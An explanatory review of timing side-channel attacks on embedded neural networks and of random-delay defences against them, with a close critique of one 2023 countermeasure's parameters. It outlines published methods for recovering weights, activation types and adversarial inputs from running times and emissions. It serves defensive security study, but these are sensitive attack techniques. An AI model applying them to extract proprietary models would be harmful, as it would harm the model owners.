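# Random delays and dummy operations against timing analysis of neural networks, and what they cost in wide fully-connected layers

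## How running time can reveal a neural network

A timing side channel leaks secret information about data or code through how long a computation takes. Cryptographers have studied such leaks since the 1990s. If a program runs slightly longer for one key than for another, anyone who can time it precisely enough can learn something about the key. Neural networks have the same weakness when they run on small processors, such as those in fitness trackers, medical sensors and smart-home devices. Whoever trained the network often wants to keep it secret, but anyone who buys the device has physical access to the processor.

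One source of the leak is the activation function, a nonlinear formula that each neuron applies before passing on its result. Some activation functions take far longer to compute than others. Desynchronization, a defence that hardware-security researchers proposed for neural networks in 2023, adds a random delay to every activation to make this difference harder to detect. The slowdown depends largely on how much other arithmetic the network does for each activation.

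### Counting the work in a layer

A neuron takes in n numbers and gives out one. It multiplies each input x₁, …, xₙ by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies the activation function f and outputs y = f(z). Training sets the weights and biases, which are most of what an attacker could steal.

The number n is the neuron's fan-in. In a fully-connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so n equals the previous layer's width, which is its number of neurons. The width of the fully-connected layer itself is m.

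In a fully-connected layer with n inputs and m neurons, each neuron does n multiplications and n additions (n − 1 to combine the products and one for the bias), then computes one activation. The whole layer therefore needs nm multiplications, nm additions and m activations. The small test network in *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) has 7 inputs and 5 neurons in its first computing layer, which therefore needs 35 multiplications, 35 additions and 5 activations. The output layer of VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, is much larger, with 1000 neurons fed by the 4096 neurons of the last hidden layer. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) counts 4096 multiplications and 4096 additions for each output neuron, so the full layer needs about 4.1 million of each, but only 1000 activations.

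A layer performs 2n arithmetic operations for each activation, regardless of m. A slow activation function can therefore take up a very small share of the running time in a wide network, though its share is large in a narrow one.

### The activation functions

Most of the evidence on timing comes from three activation functions. The last two columns show each function's output for weighted sums of −1 and 1.

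| Function | Formula | z = −1 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, z) | 0 | 1 |
| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| tanh (hyperbolic tangent) | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.762 | 0.762 |

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1. The two are related by tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1. Two newer functions, Swish and GELU, also appear in recent work. Swish, in its common form, is z·sigmoid(z), and GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z.

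On a microcontroller, a layer's running time depends on its activation type, meaning which activation function it uses. ReLU needs little more than a comparison, while sigmoid and tanh need exponentials and a division. A small processor typically computes an exponential by running a library routine many instructions long.

Running time can also depend on the input value, which is called input dependence. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, explain this with ReLU, the simplest case. A conventional program compares the input z with zero and then branches to one of two pieces of code. The two paths can take different amounts of time because the processor fetches instructions from flash memory in advance, and because the pieces of code may differ in length. Exponential routines have more places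 where this can happen.

### Who holds the clock

The attacker in this literature has fairly limited access. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who has a device running an unknown network, feeds it inputs, sees the outputs, and measures the device from outside without disturbing it. The attacker cannot read the intermediate values, and the manufacturer has presumably blocked the obvious approach of copying the program from memory. The paper's example is a customer who legally buys a copy of the network and wants its internal details. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) classes this as a black-box attack, which needs minimal prior knowledge.

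Later papers make mostly the same assumptions about the attacker. In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) assume an attacker with physical access, control of the inputs and an electromagnetic probe, arguing that such devices usually run one simple program and leave no room for malicious software alongside it. Tyvodar and colleagues add that the attacker may first time known activation functions, build a statistical model of each, and then compare the unknown device with those models.

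A timing attack depends heavily on what the attacker can time, and the best case is a single activation. Breier and colleagues achieved this with a trigger, an electrical signal that their program set high just before the activation and low just after, marking exactly when to start and stop measuring. A shipped product has no reason to include such a trigger, but Batina and colleagues read the same durations from an electromagnetic trace, a recording of the faint radio signal that a chip gives off as it works. Multiplications and activations look different in such a recording. In one of their traces, a single neuron appears as 20 multiplications followed by a ReLU, and the pattern occurs 50 times, so n = 20 and m = 50 can be read by eye. They opened the chip's package to get a cleaner signal. They argue that the attack would work on an intact package with better antennas, but they leave that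 equipment outside the scope of their work.

The worse case, for the attacker, is timing a whole inference, one complete pass from input to output. This needs no probe, only the ability to send a query and wait for the answer. The measured time is then a sum:

total time = all multiplications and additions + all activations + everything else

If a layer of m neurons switched from one activation function to another, the total running time would shift by about m times the difference between the two functions' average running times. That shift could be large, but to recognize it the attacker has to know how long the rest of the computation should take. Batina and colleagues note that multiplication on their 8-bit chip did not take constant time, so the total can also vary with the input for reasons unrelated to the activation function.

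Timings vary from run to run, so researchers summarise them statistically. The mean is the sum of the measurements divided by their number. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A normal distribution is a bell-shaped curve completely determined by its mean and standard deviation. About 68% of its values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two.

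### What the activation type is worth

Finding out that a layer uses tanh is only one step in copying the network, which Batina and colleagues do layer by layer.

The attacker starts with the weights of the first layer. They supply an input x, guess a weight w, and count the ones in the binary representation of wx, because the chip's emissions rise and fall with that count. Repeating this over many inputs gives a predicted signal for each guess, and the right guess is the one whose prediction correlates best with the measurements. Once the attacker has all of a neuron's weights, they can compute z. They then measure the activation's running time for many values of z and compare the pattern with the known profile of each function. After identifying f, they can compute y = f(z), which is the input to the second layer, and repeat the process there.

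*BlackJack* (2023) places the timing step earlier in the attack. The attacker first recognises the activation function, then uses it to cut the trace into the segments that contain the weights.

In both versions, the attacker must identify f correctly to recover the next layer. Fillo and colleagues recovered all 32 bits of one first-layer weight. They chose the first layer because weights in later layers multiply values that the attacker generally cannot know until the earlier parameters are available. The table of functions shows the effect of a wrong guess. At z = −1, an attacker who mistakes tanh for sigmoid would pass 0.269 to the next layer instead of −0.762, and would then search for that layer's weights using the wrong input.

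The full procedure works well on unprotected networks. Batina and colleagues used it to reconstruct a network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained to read handwritten digits. Their reconstruction scored 98.15%, compared with 98.16% for the original.

An attacker with a probe who could not time anything might still identify the activation function by trying each of the handful of common ones, computing the next layer's inputs under each assumption, and keeping whichever gives the best correlation. Batina and colleagues already use this kind of test to decide where one layer ends and the next begins. With three candidates, it would take about three tries per layer, and the tries would add up across layers rather than multiply, because the attacker can settle each layer before the next. Batina and colleagues did not need to run this test for activation functions, so this is an inference,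 but it suggests that hiding the activation type would slow down a well-equipped attacker more than it would stop one.

An attacker who learns the activation type from running time alone has learned one part of the architecture, but not the weights or biases. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, compare the architecture to a blueprint that makes further attacks easier, and write that the weights and biases allow complete replication.

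### Hiding, masking and constant time

Hiding obscures the link between the secret and the measurement without changing the processed data. A designer can randomise the measurement, for example with random delays, or try to level it out with dummy operations, which are computations whose results the program throws away. Desynchronization is a random form of hiding. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) state in *Make Shuffling Great Again* that an attacker with enough measurements can usually overcome hiding, though the attack may become much harder to execute.

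A masked program combines each sensitive value with a fresh random number, computes on the disguised values, and removes the disguise at the end, so the signal from any intermediate step no longer depends on the real value. Under certain conditions, masking can be mathematically proven secure. It also adds substantial overhead. Breier and colleagues cite a fully masked hardware network that ran only 3.5% slower but took up 5.9 times the chip area. Masking doesn't by itself equalize running times, so a masked ReLU and a masked sigmoid, which are still different programs, may take different amounts of time.

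A constant-time implementation addresses the cause of the leak by making running time independent of secret and input values. The programmer does this by avoiding branches and memory accesses that depend on the data. In cryptography, the function is usually public and only the data is secret. Here the choice of activation function is also secret, so the requirement is stricter. If tanh always took 100 cycles and ReLU always took 10, each running time would be independent of the input, but an attacker could easily tell the functions apart by timing them. To hide the activation type, all the functions must take the same time, which requires padding the faster ones.

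### Why shuffling leaves the activation exposed

Shuffling is the best-known hiding method for neural networks on ordinary processors. Before each inference, the program picks a random order for the n multiplications inside a neuron and performs them in that order. The sum z stays the same, apart from rounding. Shuffling weakens the attacker's correlation method, which relies on the program using the same weight at the same moment in every trace.

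Shuffling is a serious obstacle to weight recovery. In *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling*, Brosch, Probst and Sigl conclude that it makes an attack on a commonly used network infeasible in reasonable time. Puškáč and colleagues cite Brosch, Probst and Sigl's estimate that attacking a tiny network, with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, would take roughly 47 million measurements.

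Shuffling the multiplications doesn't change how long an activation function such as tanh takes, because the function waits for all n products, whatever their order, and then runs as before. Breier and colleagues identify this as the gap they want to fill. Mohammadi and colleagues list shuffling among the defences against timing attacks, which may be fair for some leaks but not for this one.

One could also shuffle the order of the activations. Narkthong and Xu's modified processor permutes loop iterations, and one of their examples is a loop that applies ReLU across a layer, though their security tests cover only multiply-and-add operations. The neurons of a layer normally share one activation function, so an attacker who times the m activations in scrambled order still collects the same m durations, with the same mean and total. But the attacker no longer knows which duration belongs to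 which neuron, which makes it harder to match running times to input values. Matching them helps distinguish functions with similar average times, such as sigmoid and tanh.

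## Measurements of unprotected activation functions

Batina and colleagues were the first to measure how long different activation functions take. They ran networks on an 8-bit microcontroller, the ATmega328P, with random inputs between −2 and 2, and timed each function from 2000 electromagnetic traces. ReLU took about 6 microseconds (µs). Sigmoid and tanh averaged more than 180 µs, about thirty times as long. Softmax, which turns the output layer's results into probabilities, averaged 814 µs. Its time depends on the number of output neurons because it computes an exponential for each one.

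Breier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 on an ARM Cortex-M4, a 32-bit processor, running at 7 MHz. They used 2000 random inputs per function from the same range. In May 2026 Tyvodar and colleagues published two more sets of measurements from a Cortex-M4 at 84 MHz. One set covers inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.01. The other covers −500 to 500 in steps of 1 and also includes GELU and Swish. They timed every input five times, which gives 5005 measurements per function over the wider range.

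The table shows mean times in µs, with the minimum and maximum in brackets where the papers give them.

| Measurement | Inputs | ReLU | sigmoid | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues, ATmega328P | −2 to 2 | 5.98 (5.88–6.07) | 189.1 (152.2–222.1) | 184.9 (51.9–210.7) |
| Breier and colleagues, Cortex-M4, 7 MHz | −2 to 2 | 20.7 (20.6–20.9) | 448.5 (392.0–484.5) | 517.0 (437.5–598.5) |
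| Tyvodar and colleagues, Cortex-M4, 84 MHz | −8 to 8 | 0.143 | 2.63 | 4.80 |
| Tyvodar and colleagues, same chip | −500 to 500 | 0.107 (always) | 1.92 (1.44–2.52) | 1.87 (1.45–2.68) |

ReLU is far faster than the other two in every row, so anyone who can time a single activation can recognise it. The difference between sigmoid and tanh varies across the measurements. Sigmoid is slightly slower on the 8-bit chip, while tanh is 15% slower in Breier and colleagues' measurements. In Tyvodar and colleagues' measurements, tanh is 82% slower over the narrow range, but the two are nearly equal over the wide range. Batina and colleagues also timed a Cortex-M3 at 84 MHz, where the two had similar minimum times but tanh had the higher average. Tanh has no single running time, so an attacker who wants reference timings has to take them on the same chip as the target, with the same library and preferably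 the same compiler settings.

Execution time depends at least as much on the software as on the chip. Multiplying Breier and colleagues' mean times by their clock speed gives about 145 cycles for ReLU, 3140 for sigmoid and 3620 for tanh. Tyvodar and colleagues counted about 12, 221 and 403 cycles on the same type of processor core. Breier and colleagues turned off compiler optimisation to make the timing more precise, while Tyvodar and colleagues left it on, used single-precision numbers and enabled the chip's floating-point hardware. Manufacturers have little reason to ship unoptimised code, so the faster figures are probably closer to those of a real product.

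### The choice of inputs

Tyvodar and colleagues' wide-range averages need careful interpretation because only 17 of the 1001 inputs lie between −8 and 8, where the functions curve most. For about four-fifths or more of the rest of the range, e⁻ᶻ is too large or too small for a 32-bit number, and library routines tend to finish early then.

GELU's average over the wide range is misleading. At 103 cycles it was the lowest after ReLU, against 157 for tanh, 161 for sigmoid and 174 for Swish, but GELU's slowest measurement was 503 cycles. Its median was 1.167 µs, its mean 1.232 µs and its standard deviation 0.540 µs. The mean and standard deviation would be close to these values if about 15 of the 1001 inputs took 5 to 6 µs and the rest took about 1.17 µs. This calculation from the published summary is not in the paper, but it suggests that GELU is slow for a handful of inputs, most likely those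 near zero. Many weighted sums in a working network are near zero, so GELU could easily be the slowest of the five functions there.

The wider range doesn't explain everything, though. The slowest tanh measurement between −500 and 500 took about 225 cycles, well below the 403 cycles for the narrow range, even though both sets include every whole number from −8 to 8. The code or its compilation presumably changed between the two experiments. The slower tanh may have computed two exponentials, eᶻ and e⁻ᶻ, as in the textbook formula, which would take almost twice as long as sigmoid's single exponential.

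All of these measurements come from better conditions than an attacker would normally have. Batina and colleagues had opened the chip's package, and Breier and colleagues had their trigger signal. Tyvodar and colleagues read the processor's own cycle counter from inside the program, with interrupts disabled and after a warm-up run, and timed each function outside a network. The differences are real and large, but we can't tell from these measurements how clearly an outsider would see them in a finished device.

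### Where the extra cycles come from

The simplest cause of timing differences is the branch in a conventional ReLU. In *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021) worked out that this branch takes one cycle in one direction and three in the other on a Cortex-M4, so positive inputs took two cycles longer. Breier and colleagues' fastest and slowest ReLU times differ by about 0.3 µs, which is also about two cycles at 7 MHz, and positive inputs were again slower.

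The compiler can remove this leak without the programmer intending it. When Tyvodar and colleagues compiled an ordinary one-line ReLU, the compiler used a conditional move instead of a branch. This instruction overwrites the value with zero or leaves it unchanged, depending on the comparison, and takes the same time either way. Their ReLU took exactly 9 cycles for every input over the wide range. Whether ReLU's timing reveals the sign of its input therefore depends on how the programmer wrote it and how the compiler translated it.

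Exponentials are harder to keep regular. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, examined one library routine closely. It is the single-precision exponential, expf, in a library that Intel supplies for protected server programs. They counted 11 different ways for it to return a result. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. If x is above 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, and the routine returns after 17 instructions. If x is below about −103.97, the result is too small, and it returns after 18.
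2. If x is further from zero than about 0.35, the routine rewrites it as k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r is small, because eˣ = 2ᵏ·eʳ. Up to a distance of about 1.04, k can only be 1 or −1 and the code takes a shortcut. Beyond that it has to work k out.
3. If x is closer to zero than 2⁻²⁸, the answer is practically 1, and the routine returns early.
4. In the remaining cases it approximates eʳ with a short formula and, where necessary, multiplies by 2ᵏ.

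Each of these tests sends different inputs through different amounts of code. Spielman and colleagues found other optimised versions with a similar structure, and suggest that machine-learning developers worry about speed or pay less attention to security, so nobody has hardened these maths functions the way cryptographers hardened their libraries.

The same structure may explain a pattern in the microcontroller data. Breier and colleagues found that their timings fell into clusters depending on the input, with two clusters for ReLU and three each for sigmoid and tanh. For tanh, inputs near zero took about 440 µs, while the slowest cluster averaged 590 µs. They did not trace the clusters to specific code. But for inputs between −2 and 2, the routine above has three main paths, for absolute values below 0.35, from 0.35 to 1.04, and above 1.04. If their library used similar cut-offs, one would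 expect three clusters.

A machine-learning framework can add further branches. Spielman and colleagues give the example of the sigmoid in TensorFlow Lite, a version of Google's framework for small devices. Before calling the maths library, the code checks the input and either picks between different functions or returns 1.

### Leaking the function and leaking the input

Execution time separately leaks the type of activation function and information about its input, and the two effects differ in size. In Breier and colleagues' data, the mean times of ReLU and sigmoid differ by 428 µs, while sigmoid's times span only 93 µs across inputs and tanh's span 161 µs. No input gives sigmoid a time that could be mistaken for ReLU's. But the means of sigmoid and tanh differ by only 69 µs, which is less than the span of either function, and any measurement between 437.5 and 484.5 µs could have come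 from either.

An attacker can distinguish sigmoid from tanh by comparing their average times over many measurements or by looking at how the time varies with the input. The second method is more useful on the 8-bit chip, where the averages differ by only about 2%. Batina and colleagues found that tanh's times were more symmetric between positive and negative inputs than sigmoid's, and that tanh's minimum time was about a third of sigmoid's.

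An attacker may also target the input dependence itself. If the attacker already knows that a layer uses tanh, an unusually short running time shows that the weighted sum was close to zero. Even this rough information is useful, because the sum depends on the secret weights and the user's data. A defence that equalised the average times of all functions but left the clusters in place would still leak this information.

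### Fooling a network with a stopwatch

Nakai and colleagues used the dependence of timing on the input to attack a network's decisions without learning its weights. They built adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Attackers usually construct these from the network's internal parameters or from the probabilities it assigns to each answer. Here the attacker sees only the final label and how long the network took to produce it.

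In simulations, switching on more neurons in a network tended to lower the probability of the correct label. With a branching ReLU, each neuron that switches on makes inference slightly longer, so an attacker who slows the network down is probably also making it more likely to be wrong.

To attack an image, the attacker times the network twice for each pixel, once with the pixel brightened by a small amount ε and once with it darkened by ε, and records which direction took longer. The attacker then moves all the pixels at once, each by ε in its slower direction. If the network still labels the image correctly, the attacker raises ε by 0.05 and repeats the process. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so each round takes 1568 queries, and reaching ε = 0.15 takes 4704. With sigmoid, the attacker picks the faster direction, because sigmoid neurons that switch on tend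 to finish sooner.

Over 1000 digits on a Cortex-M4, the attack needed an average ε of 0.16 to cause a mistake, while random noise needed 0.35. A network for recognising small colour photographs on a Cortex-M7 gave a similar result, with 0.26 for the attack and 0.44 for random noise.

To check the cause, Nakai and colleagues added two dummy instructions to the shorter path of ReLU. In a test with one image of each digit, the average ε rose from 0.135 to 0.38, which was worse for the attacker than adding random noise. In a test with 1000 digits, the attack did about as badly as noise. The fix added 56 bytes of code and about 2 µs to each inference, or 0.001% of the running time. However, it only closes the input leak. A ReLU padded by two cycles is still many times faster than a sigmoid, so the activation type is as exposed as before.

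It's hard to see how the attack could detect a two-cycle difference. Two cycles last about 17 nanoseconds on that chip, and the overhead figures imply that one inference took roughly 0.2 seconds, so a single neuron switching on would change the total by about one part in ten million. The attack program also ran on a computer connected by a serial link, and the published algorithm times each query only once. Perhaps the two paths of the original code differed by more than the branch, since the positive path also had to read the input again. The assembly rewrite would have removed that difference too. The countermeasure test is therefore good evidence that the ReLU code caused the leak, but weaker evidence that an outside attacker can exploit a two-cycle difference.

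The attack also failed on two more powerful devices, a Jetson Nano graphics processor and a Coral Edge TPU (a chip built for neural networks), where it did no better than random noise. Nakai and colleagues assume that these devices compute many activations in parallel, so the small timing differences no longer accumulate.

### Protected server programs

Spielman and colleagues studied the leak in Intel SGX, which runs a program inside an enclave, a region of memory that even the server's operating system cannot read. A company might use an enclave to run its network on someone else's servers. The researchers assume that the attacker controls the operating system and knows the network's architecture and activation functions, but not its weights.

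The attack counts instructions instead of using a clock. The operating system can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and detect which page of memory, a block of 4096 bytes, the program has just accessed. The number of instructions spent on each page shows, without noise, which path the exponential took.

An attacker who can tell which path the exponential routine takes can work out a weight. Suppose the program multiplies the attacker's input by a secret number c and then computes the exponential. The attacker tries different inputs to find the one where the routine switches from its normal path to the overflow path. If that happens at 3.2164, then 3.2164 × c equals the overflow threshold, 88.72168, so c is about 27.584. A real neuron has n weights and a bias, so the attacker needs n + 1 switching points to get n + 1 equations to solve.

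Spielman and colleagues tried this attack on a network that predicts medical insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, and they recovered all 1100 weights and 100 biases. About 20 queries per weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 gave more than five correct decimal places. The layer's activation function was the plain exponential, an unusual choice that makes the attack as simple as possible. They also attacked sigmoid, but deeper layers are harder because sigmoid only outputs numbers between 0 and 1, so the next layer's weighted sums will rarely get near 88. The attacker must then rely on the cut-offs near zero, and may not be able to reach those either. They recovered some of the parameters in deeper layers, under specific conditions.

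We can infer little from this result about timing attacks, because a difference of one instruction is easy to count but very hard to time. It does make input dependence more serious, because the input leak could expose weights directly, which the activation type alone cannot do. On a microcontroller, an attacker who could time single activations cleanly enough to see the edges between clusters could in principle set up the same equations, though nobody in these studies has tried it.

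### Timing leaks in matrix multiplication

On large processors, the multiplications can also leak. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) timed Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit in recent Xeon server processors that multiplies blocks of numbers at once. A program with 1000 of these block multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. The unit seems to do less work on zeros.

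They turned this into an attack on a network with a single layer. The attacker sends a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, then the same pattern with the two swapped, and keeps the slower one if the time difference is large enough. A non-zero input takes extra time only when it is multiplied by a non-zero weight. Over many rounds, the slower patterns therefore have non-zero inputs more often at positions with non-zero weights than at positions with zero weights. After 50 minutes, the attack had correctly identified which of 64 weights were zero. It needed no special privileges or physical access, but it did not reveal the values of the non-zero weights, and the researchers did not test it on a network with several layers.

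*GATEBLEED* (2025) describes another timing leak in the same unit. To save power, the processor switches off parts of AMX when they are idle, so an operation takes longer if the unit has not been used recently. An attacker can use this delay to find out whether a program has just done a matrix multiplication. This matters for networks that skip some layers on easy inputs or send different inputs to different parts of the network.

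Neither AMX study measured an activation function, but both are relevant to timing a whole inference on such a processor, where the duration of multiplications also changes with the data. That variation could hide a small difference between activation functions or reveal other secrets. Dizani and colleagues suggest delaying responses at random, which would make them slower, but did not test this. They did test keeping the AMX unit active all the time, which used 2.59% to 12.33% more power. *GATEBLEED* lists dummy AMX operations among the possible fixes.

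## Choosing a delay that hides function and input

Breier and colleagues proposed desynchronization for neural networks in 2023. They took the idea from cryptographic software, where designers insert random delays so that an attacker can't predict when a particular operation will happen. An attacker who times an activation function instead wants to know how long it takes, so the designer has to hide its duration.

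The goal was a measured time that looks random whatever the activation type and the input. The procedure has four steps:

1. Time every activation function over many inputs.
2. Find the fastest and the slowest cluster of running times across all the functions, and set the mean delay μ from the gap between their averages.
3. Take the difference Δt between the longest and the shortest single time, and set the variance σ² of the delay from its order of magnitude.
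4. At every activation, draw a delay from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and wait that long.

The gap between ReLU's fastest cluster (0.0206 ms) and tanh's slowest (0.59 ms) was 0.57 ms. The chosen delay had a mean of 0.6 ms and a variance of 0.00001 s².

Breier and colleagues chose the mean delay to hide the activation type, so that a very fast function could take as long as a slow one. To hide the input, they chose a variance large enough to make the clusters overlap. They used the normal distribution because it is easy to generate in any programming language. They expect the same procedure to work for other functions, such as leaky ReLU, but left out softmax because networks rarely use it outside the output layer.

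They then timed each function again with the delay, using 2000 random inputs. The table gives their results in milliseconds. The last column is calculated from these as the delayed mean minus the undelayed mean.

| Function | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Average delay added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.31 | 2.69 | 9.93 | 6.29 |
| sigmoid | 6.72 | 3.11 | 10.01 | 6.27 |
| tanh | 6.81 | 3.40 | 9.88 | 6.29 |

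### Why a longer average delay hides nothing

A mean delay of 0.6 ms doesn't change the average gap between ReLU and tanh, because the program delays both functions by the same amount on average. ReLU then finishes after about 0.62 ms and tanh after about 1.12 ms. The reasoning behind the mean would work if the program delayed only the fast functions, since a delayed ReLU would then take about as long as the slowest undelayed tanh.

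The measurements support this. ReLU and tanh differed by 0.50 ms on average both before and after the delay. The difference between ReLU and sigmoid went from 0.43 ms to 0.41 ms, a change well within what chance would produce.

All of the hiding therefore comes from the variance, for the activation type as well as the input. A useful way to express how much hiding a delay provides is the separation d:

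d = difference between two mean running times / standard deviation of the delay

When d is well below 1, the two sets of times overlap heavily, and a single measurement gives little evidence of which function produced it. The stated variance of 0.00001 s² corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.16 ms, which gives d = 0.16 for ReLU and tanh, and d = 0.02 for sigmoid and tanh. The fastest and slowest tanh clusters are about 0.15 ms apart, so their d is about 0.05.

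A wider spread makes d smaller, but d reaches zero only if the means match. A designer could nearly match them by giving each function its own average delay, about half a millisecond longer for ReLU than for tanh. The 2023 procedure instead uses the same delay distribution for every function.

The mean delay still matters because a delay can't be negative. A wide random spread therefore needs a mean large enough to keep every delay at or above zero.

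### The stated delay and the measured delay

With the stated mean of 0.6 ms and standard deviation of 3.16 ms, zero lies only 0.19 standard deviations below the mean, so about 42% of the draws would be negative. Breier and colleagues don't explain how their program handled them.

The measured delays don't match the stated ones either. The average delay added was about 6.3 ms, more than ten times the stated mean. One might suspect that the program's handling of negative draws pushed up the average, but the usual ways of handling them fall well short:

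| What the program does with a negative draw | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Replaces it with zero | 1.6 ms |
| Drops the minus sign | 2.6 ms |
| Draws again until the number is positive | 2.8 ms |

All of these would also produce many delays close to zero, yet the shortest of the 2000 ReLU times was 2.69 ms.

The measured spread is also too narrow. In 2000 draws from a normal distribution, the smallest and largest values typically lie about 3.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. ReLU's times span 7.24 ms, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.05 ms. The same estimate gives 1.00 ms for sigmoid and 0.94 ms for tanh. The results look like a normal distribution with a mean of 6.3 ms and a standard deviation of 1 ms, which would almost never produce a negative value.

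If that estimate is right, the device used a worse delay than the one described in the text. In *An Efficient Method for Random Delay Generation in Embedded Software*, Coron and Kizhvatov (2009) want a random delay to have a small mean and a large variance, because a larger variance leaves the attacker more uncertain. The device's delay would have had a mean ten times larger than stated and a standard deviation about a third of the stated value. The separation between ReLU and tanh would then be 0.5 instead of 0.16, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

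A misplaced decimal point might explain part of this. A mean of 6 ms, plus about 0.3 ms to generate each random number, would account for the average. That generation time is about 2000 cycles on that chip, which is plausible for unoptimised code, but this is only a guess.

### The printed rules

The preprint's general rules also define the mean delay incorrectly, as the fastest cluster minus the slowest, which gives −0.57 ms. The worked example uses the positive value, so the two terms are probably in the wrong order.

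The variance rule is harder to repair. Breier and colleagues write Δt in seconds as a × 10ᵇ, with a between 0.316 and 3.16, and call b the order of magnitude. Their Δt is about 0.58 × 10⁻³ s, so b = −3. The rule sets the variance to 10⁻ᵇ s², which is 1000 s², so the standard deviation is more than half a minute for every neuron. Removing the minus sign from the exponent would give a variance of 0.001 s² and a standard deviation of 32 ms, but the variance they say they used is a hundred times smaller than 0.001 s².

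The rule computes a variance, which is a time squared, from Δt, which is a time, so its result depends on the unit. In milliseconds, Δt is 0.58, b is 0, and the variance is 1 ms² with or without the minus sign. That gives a standard deviation of 1 ms, which is consistent with the measured times. Perhaps the program worked in milliseconds and the researchers made a mistake converting to seconds when they wrote up the results, but the match could also be a coincidence.

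A rule that works in any unit would set the standard deviation, rather than the variance, as a multiple of Δt. The stated standard deviation is about 5.5 times Δt, and the one estimated from the measurements is about 1.7 times Δt. Anyone reusing the scheme would do better to choose a target for d and then measure the delays the device actually produces.

Tyvodar and colleagues, who include all four designers of the 2023 scheme, call that scheme the only countermeasure they know of against timing attacks on activation functions. They didn't reuse its parameters. In their own version they added a non-negative random delay, whose distribution they don't name. They timed 8000 random inputs per function and then adjusted the delay until the timings of the three functions were visibly mixed.

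That is a weak standard, and the 2023 paper relies partly on it too when it calls the plotted timing patterns indistinguishable. Single measurements can look like one group on a plot even when their averages clearly differ. In the 2023 results, the averages for ReLU and sigmoid differ by 0.41 ms, which is about 13 times the uncertainty of that difference if the standard deviation was 1 ms, and about four times if it was the stated 3.16 ms.

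### Delays that are never negative

An implementer has to replace the plain normal distribution with one whose delays a processor can carry out, but the obvious replacements also have weaknesses.

Replacing negative draws with zero is the worst of these options. With the stated parameters, 42% of activations would run with no delay, and the chance of at least one undelayed run in ten measurements would be 99.6%. Sigmoid and tanh take at least 0.39 ms even without a delay, so an attacker could identify a ReLU by checking whether the shortest measurement is below 0.39 ms.

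A uniform distribution, where all delays from zero to a maximum are equally likely, does better. A maximum of 10.95 ms gives the stated standard deviation of 3.16 ms and an average delay of about 5.5 ms. But the distribution's sharp lower edge still leaks information about the function. About 3.4% of delayed ReLUs would finish in under 0.39 ms, so an attacker who times 100 of them has a 97% chance of seeing at least one that fast, which is enough to identify the function.

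The designer can avoid this by making very short delays rare, which requires a longer average delay. If the delays are drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is three standard deviations above zero, about one draw in 740 is negative. With a standard deviation of 3.16 ms, the average delay is then 9.5 ms.

*A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) offers a delay with a proven limit on the leak. Suppose the running times that need hiding differ by at most t. The program draws a number from a discrete Laplace distribution, which has a peak at μ and falls off exponentially on both sides, at a rate set by a width s = t/ε. It replaces anything below zero with zero and anything above a maximum B with B. As long as μ is at least t and B is at least 2μ, no set of measured times is more than e^ε times as likely for one running time as for the other, apart from an extra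 probability of at most

δ = 2·e^(−ε(μ − t)/t)

ε limits how much an ordinary measurement can reveal, and δ allows for the rare measurements near the edges that could reveal the answer outright, like the very short ReLU times above.

The framework deals with programs whose running time depends on private data, but one can treat the choice of activation function as part of that data. With t = 0.58 ms (the full difference in the 2023 measurements), ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the formula requires an average delay of about 9 ms. A single measurement could still be up to 2.7 times as likely under one function as under another. Lowering ε to 0.1 reduces that ratio to about 1.1 but raises the average delay to about 85 ms for each neuron.

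These limits apply to one measurement. When an attacker collects several independent measurements, the ratios multiply, so ten measurements at ε = 1 could favour the right function by up to about 22,000 to 1. Ten real measurements would usually reveal much less, but the proof does not rule out a ratio that high.

### Where the random numbers come from

Breier and colleagues don't name their source of randomness, and a poor choice could undo the defence. Many programs use a pseudorandom generator, which computes a sequence of numbers from one starting value, the seed. If a device starts with the same seed every time it powers up, it repeats the same delays in the same order.

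An attacker could then time the same activation for two inputs, restarting the device before each measurement. Both runs contain the same delay, so subtracting one time from the other leaves the exact difference between the undelayed times. Repeating this for many inputs reveals how the running time varies with the input, which helps to identify the function.

Generating the right distribution also takes some work. *Efficient Use of Random Delays in Embedded Software* (2007), which deals with small 8-bit processors, uses a random byte that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 255. C, the language of the 2023 experiments, has a standard function only for random whole numbers in a fixed range. The program has to convert these to normally distributed numbers, for example by adding several together or by using a formula with a logarithm and a square root.

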